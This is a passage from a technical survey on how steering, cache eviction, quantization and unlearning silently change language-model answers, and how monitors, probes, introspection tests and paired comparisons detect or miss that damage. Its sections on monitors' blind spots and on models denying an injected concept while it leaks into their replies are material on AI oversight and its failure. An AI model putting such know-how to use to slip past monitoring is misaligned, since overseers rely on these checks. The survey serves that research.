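| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 50% | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 50% | 55% | 50% | 48% | 55% |

Llama's errors rose from 53% to 80% with positive steering, but they also rose to 78% at a strength of −1, which should have made the model more accurate. From the positive strengths alone, we might have concluded that the vector had made the model believe falsehoods. Zolfaghari read five replies for each setting. Without steering, they were coherent and on topic. At strengths of 1 or more in either direction, they often repeated one token or short string dozens of times, and this was worst in Llama.

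The score still returned a number because every string has an embedding, including "the the the the". That embedding is always at least slightly more similar to one reference than to the other, perhaps because of length or a shared common word. The score has no category for replies that don't answer the question. If a broken model repeats nearly the same string for every question, and that string resembles the incorrect references more often than the correct ones, the error rate can settle at a high value and look like a consistent change of belief.

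Zolfaghari drew no conclusion about whether the direction affects the model's answers. Even the weakest steering in this experiment was stronger than the largest clean strength in any of the three models Ong and colleagues tested. A better experiment would use weaker steering, count broken replies separately before scoring the rest, and include random directions as controls, as the aphasia study did.

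Language models used as graders can also misjudge steered text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used one to judge whether steered text expressed evil, with the instruction that any related word was enough. At low steering strengths, the grader counted words such as "cold" and "sad", which produced a false early peak in the results. A stricter instruction with examples of what not to count greatly reduced the peak.

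### Runner-up or injected concept

At very high strengths, the injected concept dominates the model's output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues listed some of the ten most likely next tokens for each vector at α = 200. These included "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. Vectors added at early layers gave less closely related tokens, and in some settings a full stop or a hyphen ranked first. At this strength the model is no longer responding to the question, so none of these tokens is a substitute answer.

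For the fluent wrong answers at moderate strengths, none of these steering studies reports where the new answer ranked before steering. The formula for the simplified model does predict when the runner-up should take over. A candidate z overtakes the original top answer once α exceeds

ln(p(top)/p(z)) / (M(z) − M(top))

provided that the vector favours z over the top answer. The candidate with the lowest threshold wins first. The runner-up always has the smallest numerator, so it wins if the vector favours all the rivals equally. A vector that favours one rival can promote that one instead. In the sea example, Lyon never wins because the vector treats it exactly like Paris. Marseille was originally third, and it wins because it fits both the question and the concept.

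Results from earlier sections suggest that the outcome depends on what the vector represents. When Deng and colleagues swapped in Nigeria's features, the answer came from the injected concept. When Lindsey and colleagues activated Claude's "known answer" features, Claude named a random sport. Those features don't specify a sport, so it must have come from candidates the question had already brought up.

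Injecting a concept into a model doesn't necessarily make the details in its reply accurate. Bas and Novak found that steering worked about as well as prompting for personality traits, scoring 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9 for prompting. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The scores measure how well a reply fits the intended character, not whether its facts are right, but they suggest that a vector can move a reply towards a subject without supplying the knowledge needed to discuss it.

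Subtracting a vector v can be used to suppress information, as when GUARD-IT steers a model away from an author it is meant to forget, but it can also add information. At large negative strengths, the logits approach those of −v alone, so strongly subtracting a joy vector moves the model towards whatever lies in the opposite direction. Directional ablation avoids this because it sets the component along v to zero and goes no further.

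A researcher could test the next-best-guess claim by recording how the model ranks possible answers to a set of questions, then steering it at strengths that keep the text coherent. The researcher would run each question with equal-length vectors for the chosen concept, for an unrelated concept and in a few random directions. If the model gave its original second choice whichever vector was added, that answer would have come from the original ranking, but if the replacement changed with the concept, it would have come from the vector.

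## Whether a modified model can flag its own errors

A run-time monitor that has neither the right answer nor the original model can use only the modified model's output probabilities, remaining cache, activations and text. All of these can contain some warning of a wrong answer. But a signal that predicts errors well may be useless for telling whether the intervention caused them.

### Confidence in the output

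The simplest signals use the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. The perplexity of a reply is

exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(t))

where T is the number of tokens and p(t) is the probability the model gave to token t. Sorting replies by perplexity or by average log-probability gives the same ranking, so a result about one applies to the other. Entropy also takes into account the words the model didn't choose.

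A confidence score averaged over a long reply can hide a wrong name. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, for a perplexity of 1.11. If one of those tokens is instead a wrong name with a probability of 0.15, the perplexity rises only to 1.22. A monitor that measured the name's probability alone would show a much larger change, from 0.9 to 0.15.

In unmodified models, output confidence predicts errors fairly well. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 trivia questions. Average confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.752 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.761 in Pythia-6.9B.

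A monitor can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. In the earlier example, removing "Paris" left "Lyon" with a probability of either 0.50 or 0.99, depending on the original distribution. At 0.50, 15 samples would almost certainly include another city. At 0.99, all 15 would be "Lyon" 86% of the time, and checking for agreement would miss the error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error, which it defines as a wrong answer that the model repeats in all 15 samples, though not necessarily in the same words.

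### Why eviction can hide its own damage

*Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves a limit on what any monitor can determine from a cache after ordinary eviction. The theorem covers deterministic methods that ignore the value vectors. These methods score each token using keys and past queries, keep the highest-scoring tokens and delete the rest.

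With the full cache, an attention head outputs

y = Σ a(i) v(i) / Σ a(i)

where v(i) is the value vector of token i and a(i) is its attention weight before normalisation. After eviction, the program computes an output ŷ from the remaining tokens. The error is the distance between ŷ and y.

The theorem states that no formula can reliably estimate this error from what remains. For any such formula and any number M, there are two caches that look identical after eviction but have errors that differ by more than M. The proof has four steps:

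1. Take any cache and make a second one by adding the same vector, c × u, to the value of every token that the method will delete. Here u is a vector of length 1 and c is a number.
2. The method ignores values, so it deletes the same tokens from both caches. The remaining entries are identical, and so are ŷ and every signal that a monitor could compute from them.
3. With nothing deleted, the two heads' outputs would differ by c × w, where w is the deleted tokens' share of the attention. Softmax gives every token some weight, so w is above zero.
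4. Since ŷ is the same in both cases, a large enough c makes the two errors differ by more than M. The formula gives the same estimate for both, so it must be wrong by more than M/2 for at least one.

For example, suppose the remaining tokens had 90% of the attention and an average value of 2. If the deleted tokens also averaged 2, the full output was 2 and eviction caused no error. If they averaged 102, the full output was 12 and the error is 10. The remaining cache is the same in both cases.

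Xie and Alanwar also demonstrated in Qwen2.5-1.5B that the error from deleting cached values cannot be determined from the remaining cache. They shuffled the deleted values in six ways, and the true error ranged from 0.014 to 0.898 while the remaining cache stayed the same. Scoring tokens by the length of their value vectors does not help either, because rotating a vector changes its direction but not its length. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) similarly concludes that the bias from eviction can be arbitrarily large.

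The theorem rules out an estimate that works for every possible cache, but not a signal that is often right in practice. It assumes that only the deleted values change, whereas in a real conversation, a different password would also have changed the cache entries of later tokens. The cache editing experiments found many such traces. A model that has lost a fact may also become less confident, though this isn't guaranteed.

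### Evicting tokens at random

Xie and Alanwar's alternative uses a method from survey statistics. A pollster who interviews a random sample can estimate the sampling error from the answers, provided they know each person's chance of selection. The program always keeps the first four tokens, the 32 most recent ones and those with very high scores. It samples the rest as a pollster would, keeping each token i with a probability π(i) that increases with its score, and it stores that probability.

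A token that had a one-in-four chance of survival then counts four times, to represent similar tokens that the program deleted:

ŷ = Σ [a(i)/π(i)] v(i) / Σ [a(i)/π(i)]

Both sums run over the tokens that remain. In practice, the program only has to add log(1/π(i)) to each token's attention score.

To estimate the error, let x(i) = a(i)(v(i) − y)/N, where N is the total attention weight. This is token i's contribution to the gap between the sampled and full outputs. Keeping the token with probability π(i) and then dividing by π(i) gives that contribution a variance of ‖x(i)‖² × (1 − π(i))/π(i). The program decides about each token independently, so the variances add up. But it can compute the terms only for tokens that it kept, so it divides each one by π(i) again:

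V = Σ [(1 − π(i))/π(i)²] × a(i)² × ‖v(i) − ŷ‖² / N̂²

The sum covers the tokens that survived by chance, and N̂ is the total weight estimated from the sample. Averaged over many random draws, V closely approximates the variance of the error. V is large when the model attends strongly to tokens that had unusual values and were unlikely to survive.

This avoids the theorem because every token had some chance of being kept, so the remaining tokens are a sample of the whole cache. The guarantee applies to random draws in general, but any one draw can still miss the token that mattered.

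Xie and Alanwar convert V into an upper bound on the error relative to the size of the head's output. They average this bound over a sample of heads and call the highest average during the first six generation steps a certificate. The system raises a flag at a value of 1, where the bound is as large as the output.

The bound was at least as large as the true attention error in 96.9% to 97.7% of 12,096 tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in 98.1% to 99.7% of tests on twelve other models. The bound was loose, typically about three times the true error when the cache kept a quarter of its tokens, but it ranked errors by size almost perfectly.

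### The invented password

In one of Xie and Alanwar's test conversations, a user told Qwen2.5-7B an office wifi password in turn 21 and asked for it ten turns later. By then the program had cut the cache to 15% of its size. With ordinary eviction, the model invented a password at 97.7% confidence. With random eviction, it also invented one at first, but the certificate flagged the answer and the system recovered the real password from the full conversation.

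When part of the cache is removed, a model may say it lacks the information instead of giving a wrong answer. In one conversation, with a quarter of the cache left, Llama-3.1-8B gave a meeting room as 519 when the user had said B549, while Qwen2.5-7B replied that it didn't have that information.

Across fifty conversations of thirty turns each, the system with the certificate answered 97% of questions correctly when it kept 10% of the cache, compared with 9% for ordinary eviction. Most of that gain came from the system flagging 95% of its answers and looking them up again in the full conversation. In shorter conversations with 15% of the cache kept, it flagged 99% of failures but also 49% of correct answers. In these conditions, the certificate is good at detecting that compression has degraded the cache, but much less good at identifying which answers are wrong.

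### Predicting an error and explaining it

Xie and Alanwar compared signals on about 74,000 generated answers, mostly to questions about long documents. The signals rank differently depending on what a monitor is meant to detect. The table gives AUCs for random eviction.

| Task for the monitor | Certificate | Average log-probability of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Among questions the full cache answers correctly, find those that eviction broke | 0.77–0.78 | 0.78–0.81 |
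| Among all questions, find the wrong answers | 0.56–0.57 | 0.73–0.80 |
| Among wrong answers, find those that eviction caused | 0.65–0.75 | 0.47–0.54 |

Xie and Alanwar call eviction failures silent because statistics from an ordinary evicted cache barely reveal them. On the first task, the entropy of attention over the remaining tokens scored 0.43 to 0.51 for three common eviction methods. The gap between the lowest score kept and the highest score deleted did no better. The total importance score of the deleted tokens did somewhat better, scoring 0.67 for two of the methods, compared with 0.77 for the certificate.

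However, these statistics don't include the model's confidence in its answer. On the shorter documents, output log-probability detected the same methods' eviction failures with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. "Silent" therefore means that the cache gives little indication of what it has lost, even though the output can still reveal a failure. The wifi password shows that output confidence can also fail badly in a particular case.

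The first task is also artificial, since a monitor can't identify which questions the model would have answered correctly with the full cache. In use, a model's confidence falls both when a question is difficult and when eviction has damaged the cache, so output confidence is good at finding wrong answers but close to chance at identifying their cause. The certificate, by contrast, measures only the effect of eviction, and most of the wrong answers in this test had other causes. Xie and Alanwar had predicted that it would detect wrong answers on real tasks with an AUC of at least 0.6, and they report that it didn't.

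Knowing the cause is useful because rerunning a question with the full cache can correct an error only if eviction caused it. When the system could rerun a quarter of the questions, choosing them by certificate gained 1.7 to 1.8 times as much accuracy as choosing at random. With the smallest cache, choosing by low confidence did worse than random because it selected questions that the model couldn't answer even with the full cache. Output confidence did as well as the certificate once it had a separate threshold for each model and task, so part of the certificate's advantage is that one threshold works across models and tasks.

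None of this matters much if the program receives the question before it evicts anything from the cache. In that case, keeping a quarter to a half of the cache did almost no harm. When the program evicted first, it gave wrong answers to 40% to 58% of the questions it had answered correctly with the full cache.

### When the certificate misses the damage

The certificate fails when eviction is moderate. In the thirty-turn conversations, keeping 25% of the cache instead of 10% lowered the certificate's typical value to 0.76, below the threshold of 1, but the model still answered only 13% to 23% of questions correctly.

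The same thing happened in ten real conversations, with 699 factual questions. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results, scored by word overlap with the correct answers. With the full cache, the model scored 0.297.

| Share of cache kept | Answers flagged | Score with ordinary eviction | Score with flagged answers looked up again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0.092 | 0.297 |
| 5% | 79% | 0.110 | 0.252 |
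| 10% | 48% | 0.130 | 0.216 |
| 25% | 0% | 0.192 | 0.206 |

As the system kept more of the conversation, it flagged fewer answers, and the unflagged ones were still mostly wrong. Xie and Alanwar distinguish two kinds of damage. Under heavy eviction, the attention outputs are badly distorted, which the certificate measures. Under moderate eviction, those outputs are close to normal on average, but the model can no longer find the one fact it needs. The certificate may miss this second kind because a deleted token adds nothing to the sum in the formula for V. If the few tokens containing the password are gone and the rest of the cache is in good order, the estimate can be low.

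*Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) tests eviction settings on sample requests and picks one that keeps the rate of serious failures below a chosen limit. This protects users as a group if their requests resemble the samples, but the method doesn't judge individual answers, so it can't warn a user that a particular one is wrong. *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) names "silent loss of evidence" as the main risk of using eviction in practice and recommends falling back on a larger cache when in doubt.

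### Letting confidence decide what to delete

Some systems use the model's confidence to control the intervention. *CONF-KV* (Li and Miao, 2026) keeps more of the cache when the model is unsure of the next token and less when it is sure. Its confidence score combines the entropy of the prediction, the gap between the top two tokens and the probability of the top one. In a test that hides one fact in up to 32,000 tokens of text, the method limited the cache to 256 tokens when the score was 0.7 or more and to 512 when it was lower.

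The method found the fact 91.4% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the attention-based method H2O and 53.8% for keeping only the latest tokens. Its remaining failures came when the model was confidently wrong just before it had to look up a rare name. The program used high confidence as its test for whether context was safe to delete, so it deleted the entries that would have corrected the model and couldn't restore them when confidence later dropped. Raising the threshold to 0.8 prevented most of these failures and used 12% more memory.

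The method assumes that a model's confident predictions don't depend on earlier context. Li and Miao tested this by hiding the previous 256 tokens and measuring how much the prediction changed. In GPT-2, the correlation between confidence and the size of the change was −0.77. In three larger models it was only −0.36 to −0.41, so confidence accounted for about 13% to 17% of the variation in the size of the change. Many confident predictions in those models must have depended on text that the method might delete.

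### Probes that detect errors but can't correct them

A probe works from the model's activations, so it can run before the model writes anything. A system could use it to block an answer or look the fact up first. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, trained a probe for Gemma-2-9B on sparse autoencoder features that favour a wrong answer's logit over the correct one's. Probes can also help predict whether an intervention will work as intended. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) used activations from the first few steps of 1.4 million steered replies to predict how well steering would work, and scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

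Roy and colleagues compared probes with output confidence in the same models. The probes did slightly better in the two smallest models and worse in the other five. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the probe's AUC was 0.671, compared with 0.752 for output confidence. The probe has the advantage of working before the first word of the reply, but its AUC at that point was only 0.630.

They then tried to correct wrong answers by steering each model along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones, at three strengths each way. No wrong answer became right in any of the seven models. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or steering at a single layer and position may have been too limited. A simpler explanation, which would apply to many of the questions, is that the model never learned the fact, so steering it towards truth in general could not supply it.

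In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model decline to answer, which is an easier goal. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe distinguished the two perfectly (AUC 1.000). But adding the average difference between the activations for real and invented places made the model refuse less often and invent more. A direction built from cautious opening words worked better, lowering invented answers from about 70% to about 40%.

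Steering towards refusal can still work despite these results. Ferrando and colleagues raised refusals to almost 100% in the same model with their unknown-entity direction. The outcome evidently depends on which direction a researcher chooses, and a direction that is good for detection may not be good for control. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) also found, in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection.

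A monitor can be useful without correcting an answer, since it can pass the question to a person or a larger model. The bigger uncertainty is whether probes still work after an intervention, because Roy and colleagues and Galeone and colleagues trained theirs on intact models. Removing a fact could leave the name as familiar to the model as before, in which case a probe for invented names would have nothing to detect.

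### Asking the model whether something has changed

A monitor could also ask the model whether it notices an intervention. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) describes a test of this. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they noticed any. In some trials, he added a steering vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry". A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then identified the concept.

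Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected vectors in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so its reports didn't just reflect a general tendency to agree.

The failures resemble other failures of modified models. Weak injections often went undetected, and very strong ones produced garbled text. At intermediate strengths, Opus 4.1 sometimes denied detecting anything even though the concept appeared in its reply, as when it added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Random vectors had to be stronger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual,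 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent replies, and Llama 3.1 405B in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither reported one in the trials without an injection (30 and 50, respectively). But the models named the right concept in at most 14% of cases, and 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". A model can apparently detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, so its explanation of the problem may also be a convincing wrong answer.

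The question may prompt some of the reports. At one setting, steered Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the reports reflect real detection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models detect. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without editing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections too. Even when the models had a separate option to report a manipulated prompt, they couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. This is consistent with a general sensitivity to anything odd. A monitor could still use that sensitivity, but strange prompts from ordinary users would also trigger it.

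The prompt strongly affects how often a model detects changes to its internal state. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 0.3% of injections into earlier text, and 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6%. Signals of detection were present in the middle layers and faded in the last ones, so a probe on the middle layers might detect injections better than the model's own report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues attribute the ability largely to the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

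*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested a model that also reads images, adding a direction that encourages it to report injected thoughts. With one prompt, the model reported injections in 80% of trials and raised a false alarm on one of 12 neutral images. With the standard prompt, the same direction produced false alarms 83% of the time, and the falsely reported thoughts again included "apple".

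### What these detection rates mean for monitoring

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies come from a steered model and that a monitor detects 20% of them, the rate for Claude Opus 4.1. It would catch 20 and miss 80. The number of false alarms is harder to predict, because the true rate could be as high as about 3% even if a test found no false alarms in 100 trials. At that rate, the 9,900 normal replies would produce 297 false alarms, and only about one warning in sixteen would be correct.

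A monitor has more than one chance to detect a lasting change to a model's weights, because it can question the model repeatedly. If each check had an independent 20% chance of success, 14 checks would detect the change at least once 96% of the time. However, Lindsey found that the model failed to detect some injected concepts at strengths where it detected others, so repeated checks may keep missing the same change.

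These results may not apply to interventions that remove information. Lindsey found that subtracting a concept vector could be as detectable as adding one, but a subtracted vector is still an unusual signal, whereas a missing cache entry may leave nothing unusual to detect. Even a correct report of an intervention doesn't show that the answer is wrong, since most steered replies may be accurate.

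Training can raise the detection rate. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report injected concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, improved from detecting 7.9% of new concepts to 95.5%, with no false alarms on unmodified runs. But the models had learned to recognise a particular kind of vector. Gemma 2 9B detected 89% of vectors built by averaging, the method used in its training, but only 1% of those built by principal component analysis, another common method. Fine-tuning also lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 73.9% to 51.1%.

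Models trained to detect steering were no better at resisting it. Rivera and Africa steered five models towards chosen wrong answers to 150 factual questions, before and after this training. Every model gave the chosen wrong answer more often after the training, and Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent at that strength, but a large share of their fluent replies gave the chosen wrong answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found, however, that models sometimes correct themselves partway through a steered reply, though only at intermediate strengths.

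## Tests that compare the modified model with the original

A developer testing an intervention has both the original and the modified model, and can give them the same questions and compare their answers one by one. This paired comparison often shows far more change than their average scores do. A run-time monitor usually can't make it, because it has to work without the original model.

### What an average score hides

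Suppose the original model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the modified model gets 790 right.

| | Modified model right | Modified model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Original wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

The modified model gets 60 of the 800 questions that the original answered correctly wrong, or 7.5%. Accuracy falls by just one percentage point because the modified model also corrects 50 of the original's errors, but those corrections don't help someone who asks one of the 60 questions.

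A significance test on the net change would not detect a difference either. McNemar's test, the standard choice for paired data, excludes the 890 questions on which both models were right or both were wrong, and compares losses with gains among the other 110. If losses and gains were equally likely, 60 or more of the 110 would be losses about 20% of the time.

That result doesn't make the two models equivalent, as Singh (2026) explains in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. To claim equivalence, a developer has to choose a margin m in advance and show that the difference in accuracy is smaller. If the models are equally accurate but disagree on a share d of the questions, a test with an 80% chance of confirming this needs about

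n = d × (2.49/m)²

questions. Here d is 0.11, so a margin of two percentage points needs about 1,700 questions and a margin of one point needs about 6,800. The test with 1,000 questions is too small to settle the matter either way. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none of them had stated a margin in advance.

### Answer flips in compressed models

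Most research on these changes in answers concerns compression, which reduces the computing resources a model needs by storing its numbers at lower precision (quantization) or removing some of its parts (pruning). In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they called flips.

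A disturbed model gains almost as many correct answers as it loses. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's top two options. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the gap averaged 0.76 when Llama-2-70B was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. After one kind of 4-bit quantization, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. With four options, a wrong answer that changes would become right about one time in three by chance, and in practice it does so somewhat more often.

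This explanation applies the next-best-guess claim to small disturbances, where the top two options swap places. It weakly supports the general claim, because a multiple-choice question leaves only three other answers the model could switch to.

Removing a fact should produce a different pattern, since it gives the model few new ways to be right. On questions about that fact, losses should greatly outnumber gains. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, measure the balance as

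q = losses / (losses + gains)

In the example, q is 60/110, or 0.55, which is close to an even split. With 60 losses and only 2 gains, q would be 0.97, and McNemar's test would clearly show that the model had got worse.

Kübler and colleagues object to judging a model by its number of flips alone. The results in the table, for Llama-3.1-8B on about 25,000 questions, show why.

| Change to the model or its set-up | Flips | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
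|---|---|---|
| None, same command run again | 1.31% | +0.02 |
| Different hardware | 2.73% | +0.14 |
| 8-bit floating-point version (FP8) | 8.71% | +0.04 |
| 8-bit key-value cache and attention | 9.03% | −0.79 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.63% | −1.73 |

The two 8-bit versions flipped almost the same number of answers, but only one lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues conclude that developers should test accuracy properly instead of setting a limit on flips. That is reasonable for someone who cares about average quality, but the FP8 version still made roughly 1,100 new errors, which matter to someone who relies on particular answers. Some of those errors would have appeared in a simple rerun.

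Equal scores are also weak evidence of equal behaviour. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models from public test records. The median share of answers that flipped between right and wrong was 12.0%, while the median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but answers still flipped in 128 of them. In the most extreme of these, 34 of 198 answers became wrong and 34 others became right.

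The usual count of flips leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. If the original model answers Wallace and the modified one answers Huxley, both are graded wrong and no flip is counted. Dutta and colleagues found that including such changes would increase their multiple-choice counts by about 20% to 40%. Studying substitute answers therefore requires the answers as well as the grades.

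### Why the original must also run more than once

Even an unmodified model can give different answers to the same prompt under greedy decoding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server processes several requests together, and how it groups them can affect that order. If two tokens have almost equal logits, this tiny difference can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that token.

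*Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) measured this noise in Qwen3-4B with 3,380 questions from five benchmarks. Restarting the unmodified model changed the text of about a quarter of its replies and flipped 1.38% of the grades. Sending the same questions in a different order flipped 1.72%. On one arithmetic problem, the model gave the correct answer, 26, in all three restarts. Turning on a speed-up that shouldn't affect the answer led it to insert one extra word and then answer 13.

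Storing the key-value cache at 8-bit precision flipped 3.36% of the grades, about twice as many as reordering did. Compared with one run of the original model, 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong, so accuracy hardly changed. This is a real case of the cancellation in the worked example. If that example had the same noise as Rane's reordered runs, about 17 of its 110 flips would have occurred without any intervention.

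A single rerun gives a poor estimate of the noise. In Rane's experiment, pairs of restarts differed on 25 to 62 questions. When Rane used the pair that differed least as the standard, the test wrongly failed an unmodified copy of the model. Rane recommends at least three runs of the original, including some with the questions in a different order. Another option is software that does each request's arithmetic in the same order whatever else the server is processing. This removed all the noise but made the model about 4% slower. With this software, the 8-bit cache still flipped 3.91% of the grades.

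The modified model needs repeat runs too, because an intervention can make it less stable. For one of the two models in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), a restart flipped no decisions at 16-bit precision, up to 5 at 8-bit and up to 20 at 4-bit. Quantizing the model to 4-bit precision itself flipped 139. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), small changes to the prompts moved Llama-3.1-8B's scores about 58 times as much as reruns did.

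Noise mostly changes answers when the model's top two tokens are nearly tied. In Rane's tests, 70% of the flips caused by supposedly harmless speed-ups were in the tenth of questions with the smallest gaps between those tokens. A flip is therefore better evidence of an intervention's effect when the original model answers the question confidently every time.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by dropping test questions that the original model always gets right or always gets wrong. When they sampled ten answers to each question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they could drop nearly half the questions and still keep 1,662 of the 1,864 flips caused by the 8-bit cache. In a test of unlearning, this could remove the most useful questions, because a developer usually wants to delete something the model knows well.

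### Searching for knowledge holes

Even a careful paired comparison reveals only the damage that affects answers to its questions. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for questions that would expose unintended damage. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer wasn't part of the material to forget.

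They first took keywords from the material to be forgotten and asked a language model to write harmless questions about them, called neighbouring questions. For a text on mixing chemicals for a bomb, a neighbouring question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. These questions did not depend on any unlearned model's answers.

The second method was adaptive. Ko and colleagues trained another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. A judge model gave each attempt a reward:

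- An invalid question earned 0.
- A valid question with a readable reply earned up to 9, with more for a worse reply.
- A valid question with a gibberish reply earned 10.

Bonuses for variety discouraged the question writer from repeating itself. The researchers kept the questions that scored 10, then removed near-duplicates and any questions answerable from the material to be forgotten.

They tested four unlearning methods. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on material the model should keep, and also trains it to give irrelevant replies to harmful prompts. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a term that keeps other predictions close to the original model's. NPOGD combines negative preference optimization with ordinary training on material to keep. RMU scrambles activations, as described earlier. The first three removed harmful replies from Mistral-7B, and RMU removed hazardous biology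 from Zephyr-7B.

A judge model then scored the replies from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the unlearned models got a 1. The original models got a 1 on at most 1% of the same questions. MT-Bench is a benchmark of open-ended conversation, also scored out of 10.

| Method | Lowest score, neighbouring questions | Lowest score, searched questions | MT-Bench before and after | MMLU before and after |
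|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 6.70, 5.08 | 53.5%, 51.2% |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 6.70, 5.49 | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 82.3% | 6.70, 6.04 | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 7.26, 6.96 | 58.5%, 57.4% |

The 98.7% for RMU is 74 of 75 questions. The researchers had selected all 75 because the model had already failed on them, so the figure shows that the failures are repeatable but doesn't estimate how often RMU fails in ordinary use. The rates for neighbouring questions better indicate the damage near the removed material, because the researchers didn't select those questions by their results, although the questions still don't represent what users usually ask.

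Many of the failures would be obvious to any reader. When someone asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model kept repeating "here". The RMU model answered a general question about virology with disconnected words and symbols. On a fluency scale from 1 to 5, replies to the searched questions averaged 1.04 for GAKL, 1.05 for RMU and 1.28 for NPOGD. LLMU's replies averaged 2.69, and some were readable but irrelevant. When asked for the best way to lose weight, it answered, "Ah, the smell of freedom is so sweet, like sugarcane in Cuba".

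The benchmarks missed this damage to different degrees. MMLU scores barely changed for any method, as one might expect, since the test doesn't require the model to write. MT-Bench scores fell by more than a point for LLMU and GAKL. But in a second experiment, where LLMU updated all the weights instead of a small added set, the average MT-Bench score fell only from 6.70 to 6.62, even though about 58% to 61% of searched questions and 21% to 24% of neighbouring ones still got the lowest score, depending on the judge.

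The reward favoured gibberish over fluent errors, so the study provides little evidence about substitute answers. A developer could adapt the method by giving the highest reward to fluent replies that contradict a known correct answer. The search would then target silent errors, but its failure rate still wouldn't be a base rate.

Neighbouring knowledge can disappear quickly during unlearning. After 600 steps of LLMU training, the model gave harmful replies to 4% of the forgotten prompts and got the lowest score on 0.6% of neighbouring questions. By step 740, it gave no harmful replies to those prompts, but the share of neighbouring questions with the lowest score had risen to 38.5%. A developer who trains until the harmful replies stop could miss a much better stopping point.

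Retraining on the discovered holes repaired many of them. However, one version of this retraining raised the rate of harmful replies back to 90%. Another raised it back to 10%, and the search still found many new holes. When Ko and colleagues repeated the unlearning with the discovered holes added to the material the model was meant to keep, new searches still found failure rates of 87% to 95%.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage in models that also read images. The test questions were about harmless subjects but shared general patterns, such as step-by-step instructions, with the replies the models were meant to forget. After RMU, the response quality of LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by more than 79%, but its scores on standard image benchmarks fell only modestly. The paper measures refusals separately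 from response quality, so readers can distinguish a model that has become too cautious from one that has become incoherent.

### An automated audit of side effects

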